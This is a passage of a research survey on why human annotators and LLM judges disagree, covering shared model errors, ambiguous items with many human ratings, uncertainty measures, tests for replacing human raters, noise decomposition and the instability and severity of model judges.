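Bradley considers these cases exceptional. There were 160 questions that all 37 models missed, and on most of them the models' answers were far from unanimous. But faulty answer keys will account for a larger share of the errors that models have in common as models improve. If 2% of a test's keys are wrong and two models make very few real mistakes, most of their shared "errors" will be correct answers that the key marks wrong.

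Stanford AIMS Lab gives an example from Helm about a state law that required new candidates to collect five times as many signatures as candidates who had run before. None of the models chose D, the answer marked correct. Of the six models whose answers the page displays, five chose B. If the models had all been guessing, at least one would almost certainly have chosen D. They may share a misunderstanding of constitutional law, or the answer key may be wrong, but their answers alone cannot show which.

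Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 11% were. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

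### Defensible minority readings

Kohli's reference label was the most popular human answer, which is not always the only reasonable one. He took equal numbers of items from the thirds with low, medium and high human disagreement. Only 179 of the 1,000 items had at least 80% agreement among people. The panel's 72% accuracy on these items is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary material.

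All nine judges missed the reference label on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. But 36 of the 51 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. In many of these cases, the models probably adopted a minority reading. The judges' agreement is still misleading in such cases, but here the reason is that it hides the disagreement among people.

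Minority readings do not fully explain the errors that judges share. On the 179 items where people mostly agreed, the panel still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where each pair has a fixed right answer, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.44, higher than on the disputed sentences.

The maths lessons are harder to classify. The researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 items, so some of the models' shared "errors" may match one researcher's first label. Comparing the models' labels with each researcher's first label would show how often this happened.

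## Studies with many human ratings of the same item

When a model's label differs from one person's, a second person's label helps only a little in finding out why, while a hundred labels help much more. If 97 out of 100 people answer no, a model that answers yes has probably made a mistake. If they split 50 to 50, the model's answer matches half of theirs, and one more person's answer would determine whether it counts as wrong by majority vote.

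ChaosNLI, on which Kohli tested the panel of nine judges, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, took the items from three existing collections. Two of these, SNLI and MNLI, use the task that Kohli gave the judges, which is to decide what the first of two sentences implies about the second. SNLI's first sentences are photo captions, while MNLI draws on a wider range of speech and writing (*SHALA-LLM*, 2026). Nie and colleagues took items from SNLI and MNLI only if no more than three of the five original annotators had agreed on a label, so ChaosNLI does not show how often people disagree about ordinary items.

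In one SNLI pair, the caption describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the second sentence is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Fifty people said the second sentence was definitely true, and fifty said it might or might not be. Someone who pictures a skydiver coming down will probably choose "true", but someone who pictures a paraglider out for pleasure has no reason to think the person is falling or was ever in danger. Three of the five original annotators had chosen "true", so SNLI recorded that as the right answer.

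Five labels can also give a misleading majority. Three of the original five annotators said that a woman wearing headphones on a bench was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that she might not be. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Small samples make such reversals likely. If 60% of people favour an answer, most of a randomly chosen group of five will favour it 68% of the time, compared with 97% for a group of 100.

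Nie and colleagues checked for careless work by mixing in items on which more than 95% of people had agreed, and blocked annotators who got fewer than 75% of these right. They could not use agreement on the other items as a check, because disagreement was what they wanted to measure. The accepted annotators averaged about 92% on the check items, so some slips remain in the data. But slips at that rate cannot produce a 50–50 split, and the splits were reproducible. A second group labelled some of the items 100 times each, and its majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. Misreading could still explain some splits, if about the same proportion of every group misunderstands a sentence.

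CIFAR-10H is a similar dataset of images. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 people to sort 10,000 photographs into ten categories, and collected 511,400 labels, about 51 per image. Singh and Pakrashi (2026) found, in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, that when people disagree about an image, they tend to confuse similar categories, such as deer and horses or cats and dogs. Each photograph has a right answer, because it shows a real object that belongs to one of the categories. People disagree because an image of 32 by 32 pixels has lost the detail they would need to identify the object. The parachute sentence has no such fact to determine its right answer, though a table of votes could look the same in both cases.

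### Error or information

Researchers disagree about what to do with the minority's labels. The usual practice is to keep the majority label and discard the rest. Plank says this practice assumes that every item has a true label, so variation is noise and reducing it improves the data. Dawid and Skene's method makes the same assumption. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason for it in *AltRA-Test*. People usually collect labels to train or evaluate models, which requires one target per item, so the signal that annotators share matters, "and not the variation between individual annotators". They accept that some tasks are subjective, but argue that agreement clearly above chance still shows that the annotators share a signal.

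Aroyo and Welty challenged the usual practice in a 2015 article on the "seven myths of human annotation". *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the view that variation in annotations can reflect ambiguity, different interpretations and several valid readings. Plank agrees, and argues that overlooking this affects how researchers build datasets and how they train and evaluate models. Nie and colleagues compare the two views to prescriptive and descriptive approaches to language. An exam is prescriptive because it tests settled knowledge, whereas sentence pairs like those in ChaosNLI are meant to capture the inferences people actually make. A model that predicts only the majority's inference has therefore learned only part of the task.

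If dissenting annotators were mostly guessing, they should have little confidence in their answers, and more evidence should reduce disagreement. Riedler and colleagues had five annotators from a pool of 21 judge each of 225 sentences, first against a photo caption and later against the photograph itself, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. With captions, average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two, so annotators were still fairly sure of their answers on disputed items. Seeing the photograph reduced disagreement on 63 items and increased it on 85. A photograph can clarify what the caption leaves open, but it also adds details to interpret. Confidence does not prove that a reading is defensible, since people can be confidently wrong.

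Minority labels can be useful even when an item has one right answer, because they contain information about which categories look alike. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of image classifier on the full distribution of human labels instead of a single label per image. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar ones, such as gazelles that the classifier should label as deer. The classifiers also became much less confident when they were wrong.

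Much of the dispute is about the purpose of collecting ratings. A vote is a sensible way to find out whether a blurred animal is a deer. For the parachute sentence, the next hundred people could easily reverse the label a vote produces, and the split is the more useful result. Omar and colleagues partly concede this by proposing different versions of their method for studies of annotators' perspectives.

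### Whether models are uncertain where people disagree

If models were uncertain about the items people disagree on, a team could find those items without paying for a hundred labels. Singh and Pakrashi tested whether this is so with eight image classifiers from three model families, using CIFAR-10H and FER+, a set of faces for which up to ten people each chose one of eight expressions.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
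| --- | --- | --- |
| Images on which people disagree | 64% | 72% |
| Images on which people disagree but the models are unanimous | 50% | 33% |
| How often the models disagree when people are unanimous | 7% | 19% |
| How often the models disagree when people disagree | 22% | 54% |
| Correlation of human disagreement with one model's uncertainty | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
| The same, with the eight models' average uncertainty | 0.36 | 0.57 |
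| The same, with disagreement between the eight models' labels | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Comparing the models' labels was slightly worse than averaging their uncertainty, partly because the eight models gave the same label to most images. When the models disagreed, people also disagreed on 85% of the CIFAR-10H images and 88% of the FER+ images. But agreement between the models was a poor sign that people agreed.

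Singh and Pakrashi call images on which models agree but people don't a "critical failure case". This is too strong for CIFAR-10H, where one dissenting answer among about 51 counts as disagreement. If everyone answered wrongly by accident on a random 2% of images, people would be unanimous on only 36% of the images, the same share the study found. The actual disagreement is concentrated in certain categories, such as cats and deer, so accidents don't explain all of it, but they could account for many of these images. The models' shared label was wrong on only eight of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images in this group, and on 103 of 1,195 in FER+. Agreement between models can therefore be good evidence that a label is correct but weak evidence that people would agree on it.

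Riedler and colleagues found even lower correlations when they tested 13 models that can read both text and images. The median correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' was 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photographs. Each item had only five annotators, so the measure of human disagreement is crude, which lowers the correlation for any model.

Weak correlations are unsurprising, because models usually learn from one label per item and get no information about which annotators disagreed. To supply that information, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained two language models to give a label, a reason and a confidence score, and rewarded confidence close to the share of annotators who chose the label. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the probability Llama-3.1-8B gave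 a label and the share of people who chose it.

| Task | Before training | Trained on majority labels | Trained on disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm | 39 | 31 | 13 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 22 | 19 | 13 |
| Offensiveness | 32 | 24 | 17 |

Training on majority labels made the model much more accurate but left it overconfident. Training on disagreement reduced the overconfidence without reducing accuracy, but it barely helped on other tasks. For the other model, Qwen-3-8B, the correlation with human opinion on sarcasm was 0.34 before any training and 0.36 after training on disagreement about sentiment. Lu and colleagues see evidence of better generalisation in their results as a whole, but a team would probably still need several human labels per item for its own task.

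### Ambiguous questions and error prediction

Ambiguity also makes uncertainty less useful for finding mistakes. For example, the AmbigQA dataset accepts both "anagram" and "dyslexia" as answers to a question about what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. A model that gives each answer half the time seems uncertain, and two models that give different answers seem to disagree, but both answers are acceptable.

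In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested six uncertainty measures on three question-answering datasets. Errors became much more common as uncertainty rose on unambiguous questions, but the error rate on ambiguous questions was similar whether uncertainty was low or high. They then trained a classifier to estimate how likely a question was to be ambiguous, and used the estimate to adjust the predicted risk of error. For example, a question about how many levels Pac-Man has could be answered with 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The predicted risk of error for this question was 74% using semantic entropy alone, and nearly zero after the adjustment.

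They measured the benefit with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a system withholds answers at random and 1 if it withholds every wrong answer first.

| Qwen3-14B | Uncertainty only | With predicted ambiguity | With true ambiguity labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| AmbigQA, all measures combined | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
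| TriviaQA, all measures combined | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

In the second and fourth rows, a single predictor uses all six measures. The figures come from a version of the method with separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

For semantic entropy, predicted ambiguity helped more than true ambiguity labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Another likely reason is that the classifier's inputs included other signs of uncertainty, which could help predict errors whether or not a question was ambiguous. When the predictor already had all six measures, ambiguity information added 0.02 or less. The evidence that uncertainty is only weakly linked to error on ambiguous questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding ambiguity information corrects for this. The classifier was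 also only moderately good at recognising ambiguity, with an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

### How contested items flatter an outside rater

Ambiguity also affects how researchers evaluate LLM judges. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues reanalysed three software-engineering benchmarks:

- Code summaries: 1,163 descriptions of pieces of code, each with three ratings from 1 to 5 for content, conciseness and fluency.
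- Commit messages: 400 notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people rated each from 0 to 4 for how well it explained what had changed and why.
- Code readability: 124 pieces of Java code, which nine students rated from 1 to 5.

They sorted the items into three groups by how closely the human ratings matched. A commit message counted as contested if its highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters, with each group's share of items in brackets.

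| Ratings | All items | High consensus | Partial consensus | Contested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 1.00 (8.5%) | 0.76 (46.5%) | 0.24 (45%) |
| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 1.00 (21%) | 0.83 (29%) | 0.40 (50%) |
| Python code summaries, content | 0.69 | 1.00 (32%) | 0.55 (56%) | −0.02 (12%) |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.35 (48%) | 0.12 (45%) | −0.02 (7%) |

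The second and third rows have the same overall alpha, but half of the items are contested in one and only 12% in the other. An alpha of 0.69 is just above Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, even though raters were two or more points apart on half of the messages.

On the contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to outperform people. Its alpha with the median human rating for content was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the human raters' alpha with one another was close to zero. But the way researchers select contested items can produce this result by itself:

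1. All raters make occasional slips, including on easy items.
2. A researcher picks out the items on which the human ratings differ. Some are hard, but others are there only because someone slipped.
3. Agreement between the human raters on these items is low because the researcher chose the items for that reason.
4. The outside rater's labels played no part in the choice, so its slips are no more common on these items than on others of the same difficulty.
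5. The outside rater therefore seems to agree with people better than they agree with one another.

Suppose three people and a model answer yes/no questions of equal difficulty. All four are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | All items | People unanimous | People split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of the people agree | 68% | 100% | 33% |
| The model agrees with one person | 68% | 79% | 56% |
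| The model agrees with the majority | 74% | 79% | 68% |

On the split items, the model agrees with the majority about twice as often as two people agree with each other, though it is no better at labeling than they are. Across all items, its agreement with the majority is still six points higher than agreement between two people, because majority labels contain fewer mistakes than one person's labels.

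He and colleagues checked for these two effects separately. To allow for the smoother majority, they compared each person with the median of the others, just as they compared the judge with the median of everyone. On contested commit messages, GPT-4's alpha for "why" was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the human raters. A person compared with the median of the others scored 0.57, so most of GPT-4's lead disappeared and the rest was not statistically significant. He and colleagues then used three of the six raters to identify the contested messages and only the other three for the comparison. GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03.

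The code summaries had too few raters to divide in this way, so two raters determined which summaries were contested, and a third took the model's place as the outside judge. This person's lead over the other two was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30. Because the method makes even an ordinary rater look superhuman, it cannot show that a model is superhuman.

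Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion, though the difference for readability could have been due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges.

He and colleagues propose ranking judges by a score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a typical person. An item's weight is the average distance between a random score and the human ratings, minus the average distance between the human ratings themselves. If random scores from 1 to 5 are equally likely, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 get a weight of 2, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get 0. A judge that gave the first two items a 4 would score 0.60, whatever it gave the third. Contested messages make up half of the "why" ratings but only 17% of the weight.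 The score is therefore useful for judging a model where people agree, but gives little information about the items most likely to need human review.

### Testing whether a model can replace a human rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a model can take over a person's rating work. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and it also compares the model and a person against the same remaining raters:

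1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people whose label matches the model's, and the share whose label matches the left-out person's.
2. Whoever has the higher share wins the item. If the left-out person says yes, the model says no and the others say yes, no and no, the model wins by two thirds to one third. In a tie, both get credit.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
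4. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human work. The suggested ε is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Because of the allowance, a model can "beat" a person while being somewhat worse. Suppose an expert is closer to the other raters on 25% of items, the model is closer on 10%, and they tie on the rest. The expert leads by 15 points, which is less than the allowance of 20, so the model would win given enough items. One reason to give models the largest allowance against experts is that experts cost the most to hire.

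Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt, though results varied within a dataset. For images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. Models rarely pass when people disagree strongly, because it is hard to tell whether the model or a person is closer to the rest of the group. Calderon and colleagues consider this useful because it may alert researchers to unclear guidelines, unsuitable annotators or a subjective task.

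The test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which is often impractical. Omar and colleagues' AltRA-Test avoids this by drawing a few human labels for each item, replacing one with the model's label, and checking whether alpha falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth, so if alpha among humans is 0.60, alpha with the model's label included must be reliably above 0.56. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, 11 of which did not meet the older tests' requirements. Models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% when each model used its best prompt.

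Both tests measure how well a model fits in with the group, so a model that shares the group's misconceptions can pass. They also replace only one person at a time. Replacing everyone with the same model would lose the variety that lets one rater's mistake show up as a disagreement with another. Both tests favour the majority's view. Calderon and colleagues prove that always predicting the majority label gets a model the best possible score on their measure for comparing judges, even if a large minority consistently disagrees. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately for each group of annotators when a model is supposed to represent all of them.

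## Repeated-rating studies and when disagreement is noise

A hundred labels show how people divide over an item, but not how many of them would give the same label again. Disagreement is noise to the extent that it doesn't recur when the same raters label the same item again. It is also noise if it depends on something irrelevant to the item, such as which of two answers a judge read first. An irrelevant feature can have the same effect every time, so detecting its effect requires changing the feature as well as repeating the question.

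### Splitting a disagreement into parts

Suppose several people mark essays. Each mark is a sum:

mark = the essay's quality + the rater's general severity + the rater's lasting view of this essay + variation on the day

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term "level noise" for differences in severity between raters, such as when one rater gives low marks to everything. "Pattern noise" refers to lasting differences on particular items, such as when a rater of average severity always marks one essay down for its jokes. "Occasion noise" is variation from day to day.

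If severity, lasting views and occasion effects are independent, their variances add. Suppose the variances are 0.2 for severity, 0.3 for lasting views and 0.5 for the occasion. A team can recover these figures from repeated marks. When one rater marks an essay twice, the squared difference averages 1.0, which is twice the occasion variance. When two raters mark it, the squared difference averages 2.0, so half of the disagreement between raters is occasion noise. The squared gap between two raters' overall averages is typically 0.4, twice the severity variance, and lasting views account for the remaining 0.6.

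| Source of error | One mark | Average of five marks by one rater | Average of one mark from each of five raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Lasting view of the essay | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Occasion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Asking one rater again reduces only the occasion noise, while asking other raters reduces all three parts.

Severity is easy to correct if the raters marked the same essays, because a team can subtract each rater's average. This makes the marks comparable, though it doesn't show whose standard is right. A lasting difference on one essay is harder to deal with because it may come from a misreading, a prejudice or a defensible interpretation, and someone has to look at the rater's reasons to find out which. Averaging the marks could discard the label variation that Plank wants researchers to keep.

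The same arithmetic works for language models, with prompts and models as the raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates it with invented ratings of 120 emails in which English learners ask a professor for more time. Three simulated models rate each email five times with each of four prompt wordings. Differences in severity account for 26% of the error variance, lasting differences on particular emails for 53%, and variation between runs for 21%.

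Repeated runs of one model with one prompt have a high alpha of 0.93, but only 74% of the variance in how a single run orders the emails would carry over to other models and prompts. Averaging five runs raises this to 78%. Averaging one run from each of three models raises it to 87%, with fewer calls. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for real models. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applied the same method to model ratings and reportedly found that the choice of prompt mattered little compared with other sources of variance.

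### How often people contradict themselves

Researchers seldom check whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 relevant ones that reported this check. They then ran the check themselves on four tasks of 50 items each. Sixteen crowd workers labelled every item, then labelled them all again two weeks later.

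| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement between people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77% |

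The last column follows from the other two. Suppose two annotators have identical views of an item, and each would say yes 80% of the time. Each would contradict their own earlier label 32% of the time, and they would contradict each other just as often. People with no lasting differences should therefore disagree with each other as often as they disagree with themselves. Here, people disagreed with themselves 25.8% of the time and with each other 33.3% of the time, so lasting differences added only 7.5 points.

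These rates are not typical of ordinary data, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items that had divided earlier annotators. Some workers may have been inattentive, and others may have changed their minds for good reasons. Memory can make raters more consistent, since people who remember a label may repeat it. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which annotators became less consistent as the gap between ratings grew longer.

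If an annotator labels a text "offensive" and then "not offensive" two weeks later, neither label is strong evidence about the text, but the change suggests that the text is near the annotator's threshold for calling something offensive. A team could reasonably disregard both labels and still flag the text as doubtful.

How consistent annotators are with their own earlier labels depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert analysed the grammar of formulaic medieval Latin documents. When a phrase recurred weeks or months later, the expert gave it the same part of speech 99.3% of the time. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence in two rounds. Their average alpha was only 0.44 with their own earlier labels and 0.32 with other annotators' labels. Experts were more self-consistent (0.51) than non-experts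 (0.39). Some of the inconsistency may reflect learning, because the annotators did a lot of other labelling between the two rounds.

A rater can also be consistent about one part of a task and not another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports that an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments twice, months apart, and chose much the same boundaries but gave the segments different labels.

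Rescoring disputed items can exaggerate the improvement in agreement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored texts for subjectivity and later rescored some of them. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. The rescored texts included many on which their first scores had been far apart, so those first scores probably contained more slips than usual. Fresh scores would agree better even if the annotators had not converged on a shared standard.

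### Asking annotators to check their reasons

A repeated label shows whether an annotator is consistent, but not whether they would defend the label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues checked whether annotators would defend their labels in VariErr NLI. Four annotators wrote 1,933 reasons for their labels on 500 pairs of sentences. They later judged all the reasons with the names removed, and reaffirmed 88.6% of their own.

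Some of the withdrawn labels were simple mistakes. In one pair of sentences, the first states that an unnamed group made little effort to convert local people in Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence there. The second states that the Jesuit presence helped to convert local residents. One annotator labelled the second sentence as both following from the first and contradicting it. The annotator's reason for "follows" was that "the speaker does not understand", although neither sentence mentions a speaker. All four annotators, including the one who wrote that reason, rejected it.

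The annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item. For 129 of these (15%), none of the annotators who gave the label reaffirmed any of their reasons for it. Removing these labels raised alpha between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels with a reason that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. The second increase is weak evidence of better data, because removing labels that other people reject will nearly always raise agreement. Most of the variation remained after annotators withdrew their own mistakes, with an average of 1.5 labels per item compared with 1.8 before.

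Withdrawal is an imperfect test of error. The annotators read one another's reasons before judging their own, so some may have been persuaded to give up a defensible reading, while others may have kept a mistaken one. Of the 153 reasons for "neither" that the annotators who gave them or their colleagues rejected, 92 were rejected only by colleagues.

Chew and colleagues used the same judgements to estimate where the differences came from, by modelling the log odds that an annotator would accept a given reason. The variance was largest between the people judging, at 1.16, and some of them were much stricter than others. It was 0.94 between items and 0.23 between particular pairs of author and judge.

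Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators' disagreements fit lasting individual interpretations better than a single shared truth. Their figures only partly support this. Annotators could differ in strictness even if they all understood the sentences the same way. The variance for particular pairs is closer to what different interpretations would produce, but it is much smaller and comes from only four people. Chew and colleagues also note that two annotators may accept each other's reasons because they share a misleading shortcut.

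### How often models change their verdicts

Repeating a rating is much cheaper with a model than with a person. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four LLM judges compare ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer, ten times each. The judges ran at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model choose its most probable output every time. On the 500-prompt Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts on 0.13% of comparisons. The figure was 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

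Gemini gave the same verdict in every run on roughly 88% of the comparisons. On the rest, two runs differed about 40% of the time. If ten verdicts split eight to two, 36% of pairs differ, and if they split evenly, 56% do. So even when the average rate of disagreement is low, the verdict on a small set of items can be close to a coin toss.

Ayyagari suggests that the cause is how cloud services run the models, but did not test this. A server may process a request alongside different ones each time, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round numbers, a different order can give a slightly different total. Such a small difference would change a verdict only when two verdicts were almost equally probable. Evidence from another judge, Jev, fits this explanation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev gave a probability that an answer met a criterion.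 On one dataset, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once over five runs, and the average probability for each of these was between 0.4 and 0.6.

Judges vary more when the settings allow randomness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The rate for the median question was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight questions per judge exceeded 20%.

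Yagubyan's rate is not directly comparable with Ayyagari's. If 50 verdicts split 43 to 7, for example, 14% differ from the majority, but the verdicts differ in 25% of pairs. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers, so position may have affected the rate. The two judges are small, older models, and the answers were deliberately close in quality.

Results on the same benchmark can vary widely between studies. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the alpha between a judge's own ratings over three runs on MT-Bench ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 to 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1. Norman and colleagues, who removed most of the randomness from the output, found reliabilities close to 0.99 for some judges on that benchmark. A team should therefore measure consistency with its own model, prompt and settings. High consistency does not make a judge accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026),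 the more consistent of two judges agreed less well with people.

Prompt wording and answer order can change verdicts too. Yagubyan rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning and found a different majority verdict in 25% of cases. The figure is rough because the test covered only ten questions and two judges, and a majority of 20 verdicts on a very close question could change by chance. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 72% of the 29 questions. Ayyagari reversed the answer order for one pair of models and found the same overall winner and almost the same rate of changes between runs. But one of those models was clearly stronger, and position probably matters more when answers are close.

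Averaging removes run-to-run noise but not lasting differences between judges. Yagubyan found that 11 verdicts were enough, on average, for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini's changes largely cancelled out over hundreds of prompts, and the same models made up its top three and top five in every run. The less stable Sonnet judges changed the membership of their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. But Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked 18–29% of pairs of models in opposite orders, and running each judge more often would not resolve that. (Some of the candidate models' answers were cut short, which may have affected these figures.)

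### Severity differences between models and people

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, to separate a rater's severity from the content of what the rater sees. They had nine models answer ten questions about social media comments, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. For two neighbouring responses, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the basic model is:

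log odds of the more hateful response = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − rater's threshold − threshold for that response

A rater with a lower threshold is more likely to report hatefulness. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 multiplies the odds of choosing the more hateful response by 1.65, which would raise a 50% chance to 62%.

Sachdeva and Boudol took the hatefulness and difficulty values from a scale based on ratings by 11,143 people. They estimated each model's threshold from its ratings of 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. All nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, had lower thresholds than the median person. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds (correlation 0.52).

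The gap also depended on the question. All nine models were even readier to call a comment hate speech than their general thresholds predicted, but they were usually less ready to report dehumanisation, violence or calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the more extreme questions literally but apply the hate speech label broadly. Correcting only a model's general threshold would therefore not make its ratings comparable with people's, because the model would still over-report hate speech and usually under-report violence relative to the human scale.

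The models' thresholds also depended on whom a comment targeted. On a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims than for comments in general, and most had higher thresholds for comments about gay people. These differences are relative to human ratings, so some of them could come from how people rated comments about those groups.

Question order has nothing to do with how hateful a comment is, but it affected some models' ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, thresholds rose significantly for the four least capable of the nine models. Their odds of choosing a more hateful response fell by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84. A factor of 1.84 would turn a 50% chance into 35%. The study used only one rating per comment in each condition, so it can't show how much a model's ratings would vary under identical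 conditions.

### Whether differing answers reveal their cause

The content of a model's conflicting answers may help show why they conflict. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office in July. The model's facts were correct, and its answers differed because the question had two correct answers. On another question, about a torch, a gap in the model's knowledge led some answers to treat a battery as a store of electrical energy and others to treat it as a store of chemical energy.

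Nan and colleagues tested whether a second model could make this distinction. They drew ten answers per question from an older model, kept the questions with widely varying answers, and had o1-mini attribute the variation to an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. They then clarified the questions and drew ten new answers to each. If the diagnoses were right, clarification should have helped most with the questions o1-mini called ambiguous.

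| Reduction in entropy after clarification | Ambiguous | Both | Missing knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigQA, Llama-3-8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5-turbo | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama-3-8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5-turbo | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order was as predicted each time, so the answers do contain some information about the cause. But clarification also helped a lot with questions where the problem was supposedly missing knowledge, and in the last row the difference is only four points. The experiment had no correct diagnoses to compare with, so it doesn't show how often o1-mini diagnosed individual questions correctly.

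Nan and colleagues also had o1-mini name the missing fact, then searched the web for it and added the result to the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on its most uncertain physics questions rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama-3-8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. They did not compare this with adding search results for the question itself, so the gain may come more from searching the web than from naming the missing fact.

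*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models are poor at judging why they are uncertain, and tend to call a question ambiguous when they lack the ability to answer it. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates three causes of uncertainty (ambiguity, missing knowledge, and randomness in how a model chooses its words), but notes that an ambiguous question can increase the randomness. A model's diagnosis of its own uncertainty is therefore best used to decide what to check first.

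### Sorting disagreements into noise, ambiguity and error

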